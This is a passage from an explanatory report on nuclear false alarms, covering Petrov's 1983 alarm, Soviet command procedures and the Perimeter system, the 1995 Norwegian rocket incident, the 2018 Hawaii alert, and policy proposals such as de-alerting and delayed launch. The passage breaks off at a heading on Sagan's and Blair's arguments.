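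The operators watching the screens saw no missiles either. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) says that Petrov checked for visual confirmation before he reported the alarm as false. The absence of visible missiles was useful evidence but not fully independent, because the pictures came from the same satellites as the alarm. PIR Center objects that Petrov said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use the operators' information, and in others that it helped him decide. Both may be true, since information he was forbidden to use could still have influenced him.

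Petrov told the BBC that the odds of the alarm being real had been 50-50, and told another interviewer that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure it was false. He probably underestimated the chance that it was false. At the American rate of false alarms, a single unconfirmed alarm would be far more likely to be false than real, even in a grave crisis. But he had no comparable record of false alarms for Oko, and he had been trained to expect an attack.

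Petrov's interviews differ on other details. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* describes five launches after the first, six in total. He once described a red button at his post that was not connected to anything, but Vasily Lata, a retired general who corresponded with PIR Center's author, denies that the station ever had one. Petrov also gave several reasons for leaving the army, including his wife's health and the inquiry's search for a scapegoat.

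PIR Center treats these differences as signs of embellishment. But its own claim that the army discharged Petrov for revealing the alarm without permission conflicts with other accounts. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* says he left the military not long after the alarm, which stayed secret until the 1990s. PIR Center also credits another officer, General Yuri Votintsev, with first mentioning the alarm publicly, in 1993. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account, and the interviews mostly agree on the main points: the system showed a handful of launches, nothing confirmed them, and Petrov quickly reported a false alarm.

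RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors first praised him and promised a reward, but later reprimanded him over his paperwork. He had not kept the logbook during the alarm, when he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other. Petrov believed the investigators wanted to blame human error to avoid admitting that the system had been rushed into service. But the semi-official history reports that the defence minister also had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

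### Who stood above him

Petrov had no authority over any missile. Podvig's 2025 paper gives the fullest account of what had to happen between an alarm and a launch, though some details may not apply to 1983.

| Who acts | What they do |
| --- | --- |
| Command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces | Assess the alarm, possibly after the computer has already sent it higher |
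| Duty officer at the General Staff | Validates the alarm and calls the leaders |
| The General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | Confer, and may issue a preliminary command |
| General Staff command centre | Waits for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |
| The same leaders | Decide whether to issue a launch order |

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command removed this block by connecting the channels that would carry the order, but it did not launch anything. Leaders could therefore respond to a warning without committing to war. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) argues that Soviet designers built the system this way because they assumed leaders would not have time to decide before the first warheads landed.

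This procedure reflected a choice the Soviet Union had made in the late 1960s. Rival missile designers were promoting different strategies, in a quarrel known as the "small civil war", and a government commission settled it by rejecting launch on warning and recommending that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, and Soviet radars were too close to home to give much warning, unlike the American ones in Greenland and Britain. The planners also thought a small surviving force would be enough. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

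In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch its missiles during an attack. Podvig calls this "launch under attack", by which he means a launch after the first explosions. American officials use the term differently.

Other specialists describe Soviet policy differently. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, names launch on warning as the main Soviet option. It says the leader could order a launch only after receiving a formal "missile attack" signal, which the system would send only after radars confirmed the satellites' detections. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, also treats launch on warning as an established concept, and urges the Russian and American presidents to give it up and stop exercising for it. Podvig's later view is more detailed, but he admits that there are almost no documents on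 Soviet nuclear accidents and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

The disagreement matters less for Petrov's alarm than for Soviet strategy as a whole, because under either version an alarm from the satellites alone was not enough for a launch. No warheads were on their way, so the radars would have had nothing to confirm and there would have been no explosions to detect. According to the 2001 chapter, however, officers at the central command post could bypass these rules by creating the "missile attack" signal by hand if the supreme commander and the defence minister ordered it, which would have made a first strike possible.

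### Whether he prevented a war

Podvig concludes that officers above Petrov would certainly have recognised the alarm as false at some stage. If they had not, he thinks the leadership would at most have issued the preliminary command. PIR Center goes further and calls the night a routine event. It relies on General Lata, who says the satellites were still in trial operation and were not connected to the command system. Lata's claims are hard to reconcile with Podvig's finding that Oko went on combat duty in 1982, or with Forden and colleagues' account that the military connected Oko to the command system in 1983.

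The opposing case begins with the tension of that autumn. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier (Physics Today, *Nuclear false alarm*, 2016). The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing Able Archer 83, a nuclear weapons exercise that Soviet leaders feared might conceal a real attack. Bruce Blair believed that Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they had heard that an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide.

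Tension would have made the alarm more believable, and frightened leaders might have ignored their own procedure. A launch was possible but unlikely, because three command centres would have had to accept a new system's report of a five-missile attack. The leaders would then have had to fire before any explosions had occurred, and probably without radar evidence.

A more plausible danger was the preliminary command. Podvig writes that the threshold for issuing it was "not prohibitively high", because it was not a launch order. A confirmation from Petrov might have helped persuade the leaders to issue it, and perhaps to raise the readiness of their forces. According to the 2001 chapter, an adversary could read a high alert as preparation for a strike. American commanders might then have raised their own readiness, and both sides would have been responding to alerts set off by a false alarm.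 Petrov made this less likely. Podvig rejects the idea that Petrov saved the world, but he accepts that nobody knows what would have followed if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. He points out that Petrov did not know either.

### Perimeter

A strategy of waiting for explosions is especially vulnerable to decapitation, an attack that destroys the leadership or its ability to give orders. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a reserve system for sending launch orders, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Blair (1993) describes how it would work. The General Staff activates a special radio station, where equipment monitors communications and listens for nuclear explosions. If the conditions for a launch are met, the equipment composes an order with unlock codes and sends it to rockets as far as 600 miles away, which carry transmitters over the missile fields. The 2001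 chapter adds that the rockets would broadcast for 20 to 50 minutes, and that missiles in silos could respond without any action by their crews.

Accounts broadly agree on three conditions for such a launch:

- The leadership has authorised it in advance, probably at the same time as the preliminary command.
- The system has lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff.
- Sensors, apparently including seismic ones, have detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

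They disagree about the people inside the system. In Blair's version, a small team carries out mechanical procedures and everything else is automatic. The 2001 chapter says designers planned an automatic mode, in which the rockets would fly unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. Officials rejected it because they feared they might be unable to stop the process once it began. Podvig's 2025 paper describes a later proposal to switch on the automatic mode only during a crisis and to tell the adversary about it. That proposal did not win enough support either. He concludes that Perimeter never operated automatically and that a person always had to approve the launch. It is not known how much freedom the crew had to refuse.

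Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who receives a doubtful warning and fears decapitation has a reason to fire while he still can. With Perimeter, he could authorise retaliation in advance and wait. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and he could cancel the authorisation. The 2001 chapter gives this as one purpose of the original design. This arrangement resembles the conditional order that the Office of Technology Assessment considered for American presidents in 1981.

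The arrangement also creates new dangers. Leaders who regard advance authorisation as harmless may grant it on weak evidence, removing a safeguard when a mistake is most likely. The two physical conditions are also not independent, because a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, could both trigger the sensors and cut communications. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for one explosion. An automatic system could not make that choice unless its designers had provided for the case, and an isolated crew would have little information on which to base it.

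Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, warn that automation performs badly in situations its designers did not foresee. They also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Petrov resisted this bias partly because he had pictures to check and superiors to call, but a Perimeter crew would have had to decide after losing contact with the leadership. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept such risks when they fear losing the ability to retaliate, the fear that led to Perimeter.

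Secrecy further limited Perimeter's benefit, because the Soviet Union did not try to explain its command procedures to the United States. The system could reassure Soviet leaders that they had time to wait, but it could not deter an American planner who had never heard of it and believed that destroying the command posts in Moscow would prevent retaliation.

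## False alarms since the Cold War and proposals to lengthen the decision

When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia kept its warning system but lost several radar sites to newly independent neighbours. On 25 January 1995 the system flagged a research rocket as a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin later said he had used his nuclear briefcase. In January 2018 a Hawaii state official warned the public of an incoming missile, although no sensor had detected one. Proposals to give leaders longer to decide vary greatly in how much time they would add, and some could create new dangers in a crisis.

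### The research rocket of January 1995

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, but none as large as this one. Its foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries, including Russia, about the launch on 21 December 1994. David Hoffman reported in the Washington Post that the letter never reached the Russian radar crews, although earlier notices had (reprinted in Roberts, 1998, *NATO Expansion*, Congressional Record). Even if it had arrived, it would not have told them the exact time, because the launch depended on the weather and the ministry gave a period of nearly four weeks.

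Forden and colleagues explain why the rocket looked like a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. The first two stages fell away too low for the Russian radar to detect. The third stage burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up into view, trailing the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the height and speed of a Trident on its second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at a similar point. The radar's resolution was too coarse to show the difference.

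The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. Russian officers had considered that an attack might begin with a single missile, whose warheads would explode high in the atmosphere and blind the radars. Petrov had dismissed his alarm in 1983 partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. That reasoning was less useful here, since a blinding attack might need only one.

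Hoffman's article describes how the alarm reportedly moved up the chain of command. The radar operators risked a reprimand for a false report, but they remembered 1987, when a young German landed a small plane in Red Square and embarrassed the air defences. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the report on to avoid being blamed for a disaster. The report then set off alerts on three briefcases, held by Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. A briefcase can transmit permission to fire, but the General Staff controls the launch.

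Sources differ on how long the alarm lasted. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, write that senior officers ruled out a threat after about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for a response. Forden and colleagues cite reports that Russian leaders tracked the rocket for roughly 10 minutes, until it neared its highest point. A Russian newspaper later reported that the whole crisis lasted half an hour, which may include the time it took to stand down. Blair and colleagues put the entire Russian procedure, from detection to sending an order, at under 15 minutes, because American, British and French submarines patrolled only about 2,000 miles from Moscow.

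### How serious it was

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Others doubt that Yeltsin was involved while the rocket was in the air. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the competing accounts, including an interview with Pavel Podvig. He thinks the alarm probably went no higher than the command centre of the early-warning army. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

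Several people had reasons to exaggerate the event's importance. Russia was doing badly in its war in Chechnya, and a Russian newspaper suggested within two days that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system were resisting a plan to put them under the Strategic Missile Forces, and a public success would have helped their case. These motives do not show that anyone exaggerated. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, and the briefcase's chief designer, Nikolai Devyanin, both accept that the system activated it automatically.

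The accounts also differ on whether the alarm reached the missile forces. Bruce Blair told Hoffman that they received a signal to raise their readiness. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, described something milder, "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". Sokov had heard that the alert never reached the launch teams.

Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase that morning, a launch was unlikely. Podvig says the Russian system is not designed to respond to a single missile and that the normal procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions. In PBS's account, Geoffrey Forden says Russia's satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock, so Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack, but the satellites could not rule out an attack by submarines. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's officers had probably advised him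 to launch, but none of the more detailed accounts supports this.

The satellite evidence soon became less dependable. According to Blair and colleagues, by 1997 at least two of the nine satellite positions were empty and only a third of Russia's modern warning radars worked. Forden and colleagues cite an estimate from around 2000 that the satellites could cover the missile fields for no more than 17 hours a day. A similar rocket launched during the remaining hours would have been harder to dismiss.

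The Clinton administration proposed a joint centre in Moscow where the United States and Russia would share warning data. Forden objected that Russia would never expect the United States to report its own attack. American defence officials admitted that in 1995 the centre would only have helped to pass on the launch notice. But the notice had not reached the right people that year, and passing it on would have been useful even if Russia did not trust American data during an emergency.

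### The Hawaii alert of January 2018

At 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to phones across Hawaii saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The warning also went out on television and radio. No satellite or radar had detected a missile. The agency is a state body that warns civilians and has no part in launch decisions.

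The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the alert systems, published the findings of its inquiry that April. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing a recorded message that imitated a call from the military's Pacific Command. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the words "this is not a drill". One officer on the incoming shift said he took it for a real warning, although his colleagues recognised the drill. He selected the live alert on his computer and confirmed it. The software showed the same confirmation prompt for tests and real alerts, and no second person had to approve the message.

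Pacific Command confirmed at about 8.10 that there was no missile. The official retraction reached phones only at 8.45, 38 minutes after the alert.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 8.07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8.10 | Pacific Command confirms that there is no missile |
| 8.12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but tells nobody that it was false |
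| 8.20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| About 8.30 | Staff consult federal emergency officials about how to send a correction |
| 8.45 | The correction goes out on phones, television and radio |

The agency had a prepared message for a missile attack but none for a false alarm. Its staff had to write one, and they were unsure whether they needed federal permission to send it. They already knew the alarm was false, but they spent most of the 38 minutes working out how to announce it. A separate state investigation, led by the retired brigadier general Bruce Oliveira, found that the officer had confused drills with real events before and that his supervisors had kept him in the job. The agency then required two people to approve an alert and prepared a message for cancelling one.

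This was more a failure of public warning than of missile warning, since the military's sensors worked and the people watching them were not deceived. But like the test data at NORAD in 1979, the false message came from an exercise that someone had deliberately made realistic.

### What the proposals would gain

How much time a proposal adds to the decision depends on what it changes. Better sensors give warning earlier, while other measures slow the launch or remove the deadline. The figures below apply to an ICBM attack and use Blair's 2019 timeline, in which the president must choose by minute 17 and the first warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

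| Proposal | Time gained | Main cost | Strongest objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking missiles off alert | Hours to weeks before those missiles could fly | No quick launch; inspections needed | A race to restore alert in a crisis |
| Dropping launch under attack | At least 10 minutes, and then as long as the command system survives | Probable loss of many silo missiles in a real attack | The president may be killed before giving an order |
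| Deciding under attack | A few hours in which to cancel an order | Most silo missiles may miss the delayed strike | A cancellation might not get through |
| Better missile warning | Seconds or a few minutes | New sensors | The missile's flight time still sets the limit |
| Better preparation of advisers | No added flight time, but fewer minutes wasted | Time of senior officials | It leaves the deadline in place |

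The 10 minutes in the second row are the difference between minutes 17 and 27. None of these measures would save a president in Washington from a submarine missile that arrives within ten minutes, though some would make the president's survival less important.

### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means physically changing missiles so that crews need longer to launch them. Blair and colleagues proposed it in November 1997, nearly three years after the Norwegian rocket. At the time, the United States and Russia could still fire more than 5,000 nuclear weapons at each other within half an hour.

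The simplest method for silos was to pin open the switches that ignite the rocket engines. Crews would have to visit every silo and take out the pins before anyone could fire the missiles remotely. Removing the warheads would take weeks to reverse, and satellites and inspectors could verify the removal. Russian experts said they lacked room to store so many warheads, and considered blocking the heavy silo lids or removing the batteries that power the guidance systems in flight.

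For submarines the change could be smaller. About half of the American missile submarines at sea were already travelling to their stations in a state in which the crew needed about 18 hours to prepare a launch. Most of the others could have stayed in that state too. Crews could also have removed the missiles' guidance systems and stored them on board. Russian crews could not do this because they could not reach their missiles from inside the submarine.

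President George H. W. Bush set a precedent in September 1991 when he took US bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines that were due to be eliminated. This took only a few days. Mikhail Gorbachev responded within a week by deactivating more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. The 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to stop aiming missiles at each other did much less, because crews could reload the targets in seconds.

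In their 2019 study for Congress, Chambers and colleagues reject de-alerting mainly because of what would happen in a crisis, when each side would want to restore its forces before the other did. If both need 24 hours and one starts secretly, six hours before the other notices and follows, it will have missiles ready to fire six hours before the other does. It may be tempted to attack during that gap, and the other side, fearing this, may act rashly. The preparations would also make an ordinary crisis look like a nuclear one early on. The study adds that crews who no longer trained for daily alert would lose skill and be more likely to make mistakes when rushed.

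The danger of such a race depends on which weapons would survive an attack. An attacker gains little from a six-hour lead if submarines at sea can still retaliate, even after a delay of 18 hours. It would gain more against a country like Russia in 1997, which usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol. It would also be harder to start the race in secret if inspectors could monitor the measures. Such inspections have become less likely since Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

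Chambers and colleagues also doubt that de-alerting would reassure anyone. They point out that Russia and China keep most of their mobile missiles in garrison and their submarines in port, which suggests that neither expects a sudden American attack. Blair and colleagues weaken this inference by attributing the Russian practice largely to a shortage of money and trained staff. They also reported that Russia had prepared some of these missiles to launch on warning from their garages and docks because they were so exposed, so keeping forces in garrison or port may increase the pressure to launch quickly.

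### Giving up launch under attack

A president could instead renounce early launch without altering the missiles. This would cost little and remove the deadline at minute 17. The president could wait to see whether any warheads exploded and, if any did, retaliate mainly with submarines.

Whether giving up the option to launch on warning weakens deterrence depends on how much of the American arsenal would survive a first strike. Falcone and colleagues cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. Chambers and colleagues agree that American forces are highly survivable, but they want an attacker to keep worrying that its warheads might hit empty American silos. They also note that a secret change of policy might leak, and that a public one would tell adversaries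 and allies that the United States had given up the option.

Blair's point that the people and communication links needed to command the submarines may not survive an attack is harder to answer. Giving up early launch is therefore much safer once the command system can survive, and the study treats building such a system as a priority whether or not the policy changes. A promise not to launch early also leaves the equipment and training in place, so a frightened president could revoke it within minutes, and no foreign government could verify that it still held.

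### Deciding during the attack and launching later

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, James Winnefeld (2019), an admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed a policy called "decide under attack". A president unsure whether a warning was real could order submarines, bombers and any surviving ICBMs to retaliate after a delay of a few hours. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the retaliation would go ahead if a real attack killed the president.

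| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | Retaliation may fail if the president is killed | A close call |
| Launch at once | Retaliation | A nuclear war by mistake |
| Order a delayed launch | Retaliation after a few hours | The president cancels the order |

Winnefeld had watched many exercises and thought a president would very probably be uncertain in the vital minutes. He would still let a president who was sure launch immediately. The delay would also let a surviving president change the response as better information arrived. Falcone and colleagues support the idea and point out that a president could keep the bombers on the ground at first to avoid alarming an adversary.

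The proposal does not lengthen the first stage. Officers would still have to reach and brief the president, and he would have to choose, before the command system was destroyed. The proposal makes an error less final but, like the advance authorisation in the Soviet Perimeter system, it may tempt a leader to give an order on weak evidence.

The worst outcome would be a launch order that nobody could cancel. Winnefeld considers this extremely remote because it requires a false warning, a decision to launch, and then the loss of the command system or of the president with no successor available. His assessment is reasonable if these events are unrelated, but Falcone and colleagues describe an adversary who causes them together by planting a convincing false signal in several systems and then cutting communications. They argue that the delay and alternative links would give officers time to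 get a message through.

A conventional war could produce the same combination without any such plan. Chambers and colleagues expect an enemy to attack American satellites and communications before anyone uses a nuclear weapon, which would make false warnings more likely and cancellations harder to send. One remedy would be to carry out the delayed strike only if nuclear explosions were confirmed. The order to strike would then lapse after a false warning, even if the president could not be reached to cancel it. However, this would add another system that had to work after an attack and that someone might try to deceive.

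### The options in the study for Congress

Chambers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses looked for ways to reduce the pressure while keeping the ability to launch quickly. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of reducing the role of launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate broadened the question. They interviewed 33 specialists and tested their ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. They acknowledged that many of their conclusions were subjective, and they gave few figures for how much time their ideas would gain.

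The study judged that even perfect detection of a large attack would add "only additional seconds or minutes". In Blair's timeline, the warning teams report at minute 4, so better sensors could gain at most about four minutes at the start. The extra time might matter most to a president who had to leave a targeted building. For other purposes, the study suggested focusing on reducing false alarms by improving protection against hacking and continuing to use independent sensors.

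Intelligence about an adversary's preparations could gain much more time. If analysts noticed unusual movements of nuclear forces hours ahead, the president's advisers could assemble before any launch. According to the study, officials might read too much into such signs, but this risk is manageable because the signs would prompt planning and not a strike. The distinction between planning and striking may be less clear in a crisis, since advisers who have already gathered to discuss an attack may find a false warning easier to believe.

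The cheapest proposals would help the president and senior advisers prepare and communicate. These advisers seldom practise such decisions, so the study recommends regular exercises, a handbook for each nuclear-armed adversary, and briefings in language that an elected official can follow. It also recommends reliable links between the president and advisers wherever they are. These measures could keep a president from using several of his seven minutes to learn how the procedure works, though they would not increase the total time available. However, busy officials may not attend the exercises, or may rely too heavily on the one they remember.

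Missiles that an attacker could not easily find would reduce the need to decide quickly. The Obama administration considered a mobile ICBM for this reason but decided against it. The study calls a mobile ICBM the most direct way to make the force more survivable, but warns of the cost, the disruption to the replacement for Minuteman and the political resistance to moving such weapons around the country. It also suggests conventional weapons that could destroy some targets quickly, though adversaries might respond by building more nuclear missiles.

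Much of the study is about decisions other than how to respond to a false alarm. It considers the most likely nuclear decision to be one that follows an adversary's limited use of nuclear weapons in a regional war, when a president would have hours or days. It considers a massive attack on the silos the least likely case, which supports its view that the present risk is small. That also makes the ability to launch within minutes harder to justify, because the silos need that ability for such an attack.

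### Launch postures in 2026

None of the three largest nuclear powers publishes its full launch procedure, so this account of 2026 relies on official statements and outside analysis from earlier years.

The United States keeps its ICBMs and the submarines on patrol ready to fire at short notice, while its bombers need time to prepare. Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that successive administrations had kept the option to launch on warning but had a policy of not relying on it. Each ICBM carried one warhead and was aimed at the open ocean by default, though crews could quickly enter a real target. Falcone and colleagues reported in 2023 that President Biden still had the launch-under-attack option. The Space Based Infrared System, a newer series of satellites, has joined the old DSP satellites. The sensors are still better suited to ballistic missiles than to cruise missiles or gliding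 hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre and could arrive with less warning.

Russia's published doctrine permits nuclear use on reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies. The November 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border. The doctrine permits a launch but does not require one, so it is compatible with Podvig's view that the normal procedure is to wait for explosions. Russia has rebuilt much of its radar network on its own territory and began launching a new generation of warning satellites in 2015. The war with Ukraine has since made the network less secure. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia.

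China's launch policy has changed the most. For decades China planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, and it was thought to store most warheads apart from their missiles. According to the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress, China is now moving part of its force towards "early warning counterstrike", its term for launch on warning. The reports also say that China has built large warning radars, put at least three warning satellites into orbit and practised such launches in exercises. It has also built hundreds of new silos, which give it the same reason to launch early that the United States has had since the 1970s.

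Outsiders do not know how many Chinese missiles are ready to launch on warning or what evidence a leader would require. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and launching on a false warning would break that promise, though launching on a correct one might not. China also has much less experience of false alarms to learn from than the United States and Russia.

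## Why none of the known false alarms led to a launch

Five false alarms between 1960 and 1995 left enough evidence to compare what officers saw, how quickly they judged it and what they had already started.

| Alarm | What contradicted it | Who judged it | Time to a judgement | Already in motion | Relations between the two sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1960, Moon echoes | No predicted impact points | NORAD and SAC | Unknown | Nothing on record | Poor, after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May |
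| 9 November 1979, test data | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | Officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon | Doubts within 1 minute, a finding in 6 to 8 | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Strained, but without an acute crisis |
| 3 June 1980, faulty chip | Satellites and radars showed no missiles, and the displays disagreed | Officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon | 2 to 3 minutes, with a formal finding after about 28 | Bomber crews started their engines, and a Pacific command aircraft was about to take off | Bad, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
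| 26 September 1983, sunlight on cloud | Operators saw no missiles, and the computer reported only five | Petrov, then the command centres above him | 2 to 5 minutes for Petrov, then a wait of 15 or more | The computer had probably alerted the General Staff | Very tense |
| 25 January 1995, research rocket | The rocket flew away from Russia, and satellites saw no launches from American missile fields | Early-warning officers, and perhaps Yeltsin | 8 to 10 minutes | Disputed: three briefcases switched on, and possibly a signal to the missile forces | Fairly good |

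The 1995 entries are the least certain, because Russia has never released official details and the witnesses contradict one another. Writers usually credit the lack of a launch to trained people, independent sensors, a chain of command that kept launch authority at the top, or luck. These explanations overlap, and they fit some of the five alarms better than others.

### People who overruled the machines

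In a June 1980 memorandum that Time later quoted, Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally produce "ambiguous or misleading indications", and that he relied on "human safeguards" to catch them. According to the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie similarly told the Soviet ambassador that month that false signals created no danger of war because of the "interposition of human judgment".

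The political scientist Nathan Orlando goes further in *Salvific User Error*, published in the strategic studies journal Survival (2026). According to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, he argues that doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that officers who did not follow their instructions have saved the world from nuclear war. Drawing on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, two founders of deterrence theory, he says deterrence needs time, communication and the chance to reconsider, so he wants launch decisions to stay with people.

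A person rejected the alarm in all five cases, but it is much harder to show that any of them broke the rules to do it. In November 1979, officers discovered that the alarm came from test data by checking the raw satellite reports, which Forden and colleagues describe as part of the standard procedure. Petrov may have broken a rule, although accounts conflict on what the rules were. He did telephone his superiors, and Podvig found no evidence that anyone above him was preparing to act. This conflicts with Orlando's account, as summarized by RTVI, that Petrov did nothing and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the missiles.

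A lesser-known Soviet incident is a better example of officers refusing to follow an order. In the mid-1970s, Podvig writes, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Officers at all but one centre recognised the mistake and ignored the order; the other put its unit on alert. This is impressive for a human safeguard, but a failure rate of about one in thirty would be far too high for a launch order.

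People also cause false alarms. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East was showing a senior party official how the system worked. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the site reported a missile attack from China to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. Officers at the early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

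### Sensors that gave them grounds

Geoffrey Forden, writing for PBS, considers satellites more important. He says that in three of the four alarms he examines (1979, 1980 and 1995), officials decided not to respond when satellites showed no massive attack. In the fourth, in 1983, satellites caused the alarm. He and his colleagues conclude that American warning satellites' most important job so far has been to show leaders that nobody has launched anything.

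The timings in the table support him. In November 1979 and June 1980, working sensors contradicted a faulty display, and officers had serious doubts within three minutes. The 1983 and 1995 alarms came from the sensors themselves, and both took longer to settle, although Petrov reached his own judgement quickly. In 1995, the satellites could rule out only an attack by land-based missiles. In 1960, there were no warning satellites, and the data showing no impact points came from the same radar station that had raised the alarm.

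The size of the false attack also mattered. In 1979 and 1980, the displays showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. Satellites would have detected a real launch of that size, so the absence of detections was strong evidence of a false alarm. The 1983 alarm involved five missiles and the 1995 alarm involved one. Officers could doubt that a war would begin with so few missiles, but a small attack is harder to rule out with sensors. A false alarm of perhaps fifty missiles, reported by a satellite before radar could check it, would have been large enough to look like a real attack and hard to disprove in time.

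Independent sensors and human judgement also depended on each other. To cancel any of these alarms, an officer had to look at the satellite data, trust it more than the display and persuade others by telephone. Without that data, the officer would have had little more than a feeling that something was wrong.

### Irreversible steps kept for the top

Junior officers could take many steps on their own, but all of them were reversible. Pilots could land, and bomber crews could shut down their engines. A missile launch required a decision much higher in the chain, by the president in the United States and probably by at least three leaders together in the Soviet Union. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* notes that Hart and Goldwater stressed the many steps between a false alert and a launch. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about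 as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

This explanation fits all five alarms, because no known account of them includes an irreversible step. It also helps to explain why mistakes lower in the chain of command did little harm. SAC's controller could send crews to their bombers in June 1980 on a report that NORAD did not support, and a Soviet unit could obey a mistaken alert order, without bringing a launch much closer.

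But the arrangement does not show that the leaders would have judged correctly. No American president joined a conference during these alarms, there is no sign that Soviet leaders considered acting in 1983, and Yeltsin's part in 1995 is disputed. Officers and sensors have processed thousands of ambiguous signals, but the leaders who would decide whether to launch have faced at most one.

Reversible steps can also alarm the other side, and American officers could not have cancelled a Soviet response by recalling a bomber. In June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert, raise their own and start a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule this out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

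### Luck and calm politics

In 2014 the London think tank Chatham House reported on 13 occasions since 1962 when countries nearly used nuclear weapons, and it gave the system much less credit. It found that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol", had "on several occasions saved the day" (Taipei Times, 2014). It also concluded that the risk was higher than people had thought and seemed to be rising.

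Luck here means helpful circumstances that nobody arranged. The test data of 1979 entered the system downstream of the sensors, so satellite data could show it was false. The faulty chip of 1980 produced numbers that did not fit a real attack. The reflections of 1983 looked like five missiles but might have looked like hundreds. The research rocket flew in 1995, before gaps opened in Russia's satellite coverage. Engineers designed the sensors and procedures but could not control which faults would occur.

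The role of political calm is harder to judge. Wright says tensions were low in November 1979, which made officers sceptical from the start, but the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult. Relations were worse by June 1980, and officers dismissed the false data just as quickly. The autumn of 1983 was also tense. A declassified American report, described in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". Chatham House examined the 1983 and 1995 incidents partly to compare how the security environment affects such judgements.

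Podvig offers a narrower explanation that fits better. Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, so an attack without either seemed unlikely to Petrov despite the tension. They also knew that their equipment often failed. By this account, general hostility matters less than a specific reason to expect an attack that day. None of the five alarms came when officers had such a reason, and too little is known about the false warnings of October 1962 to show how officers respond when they do.

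### Sagan's argument and Blair's

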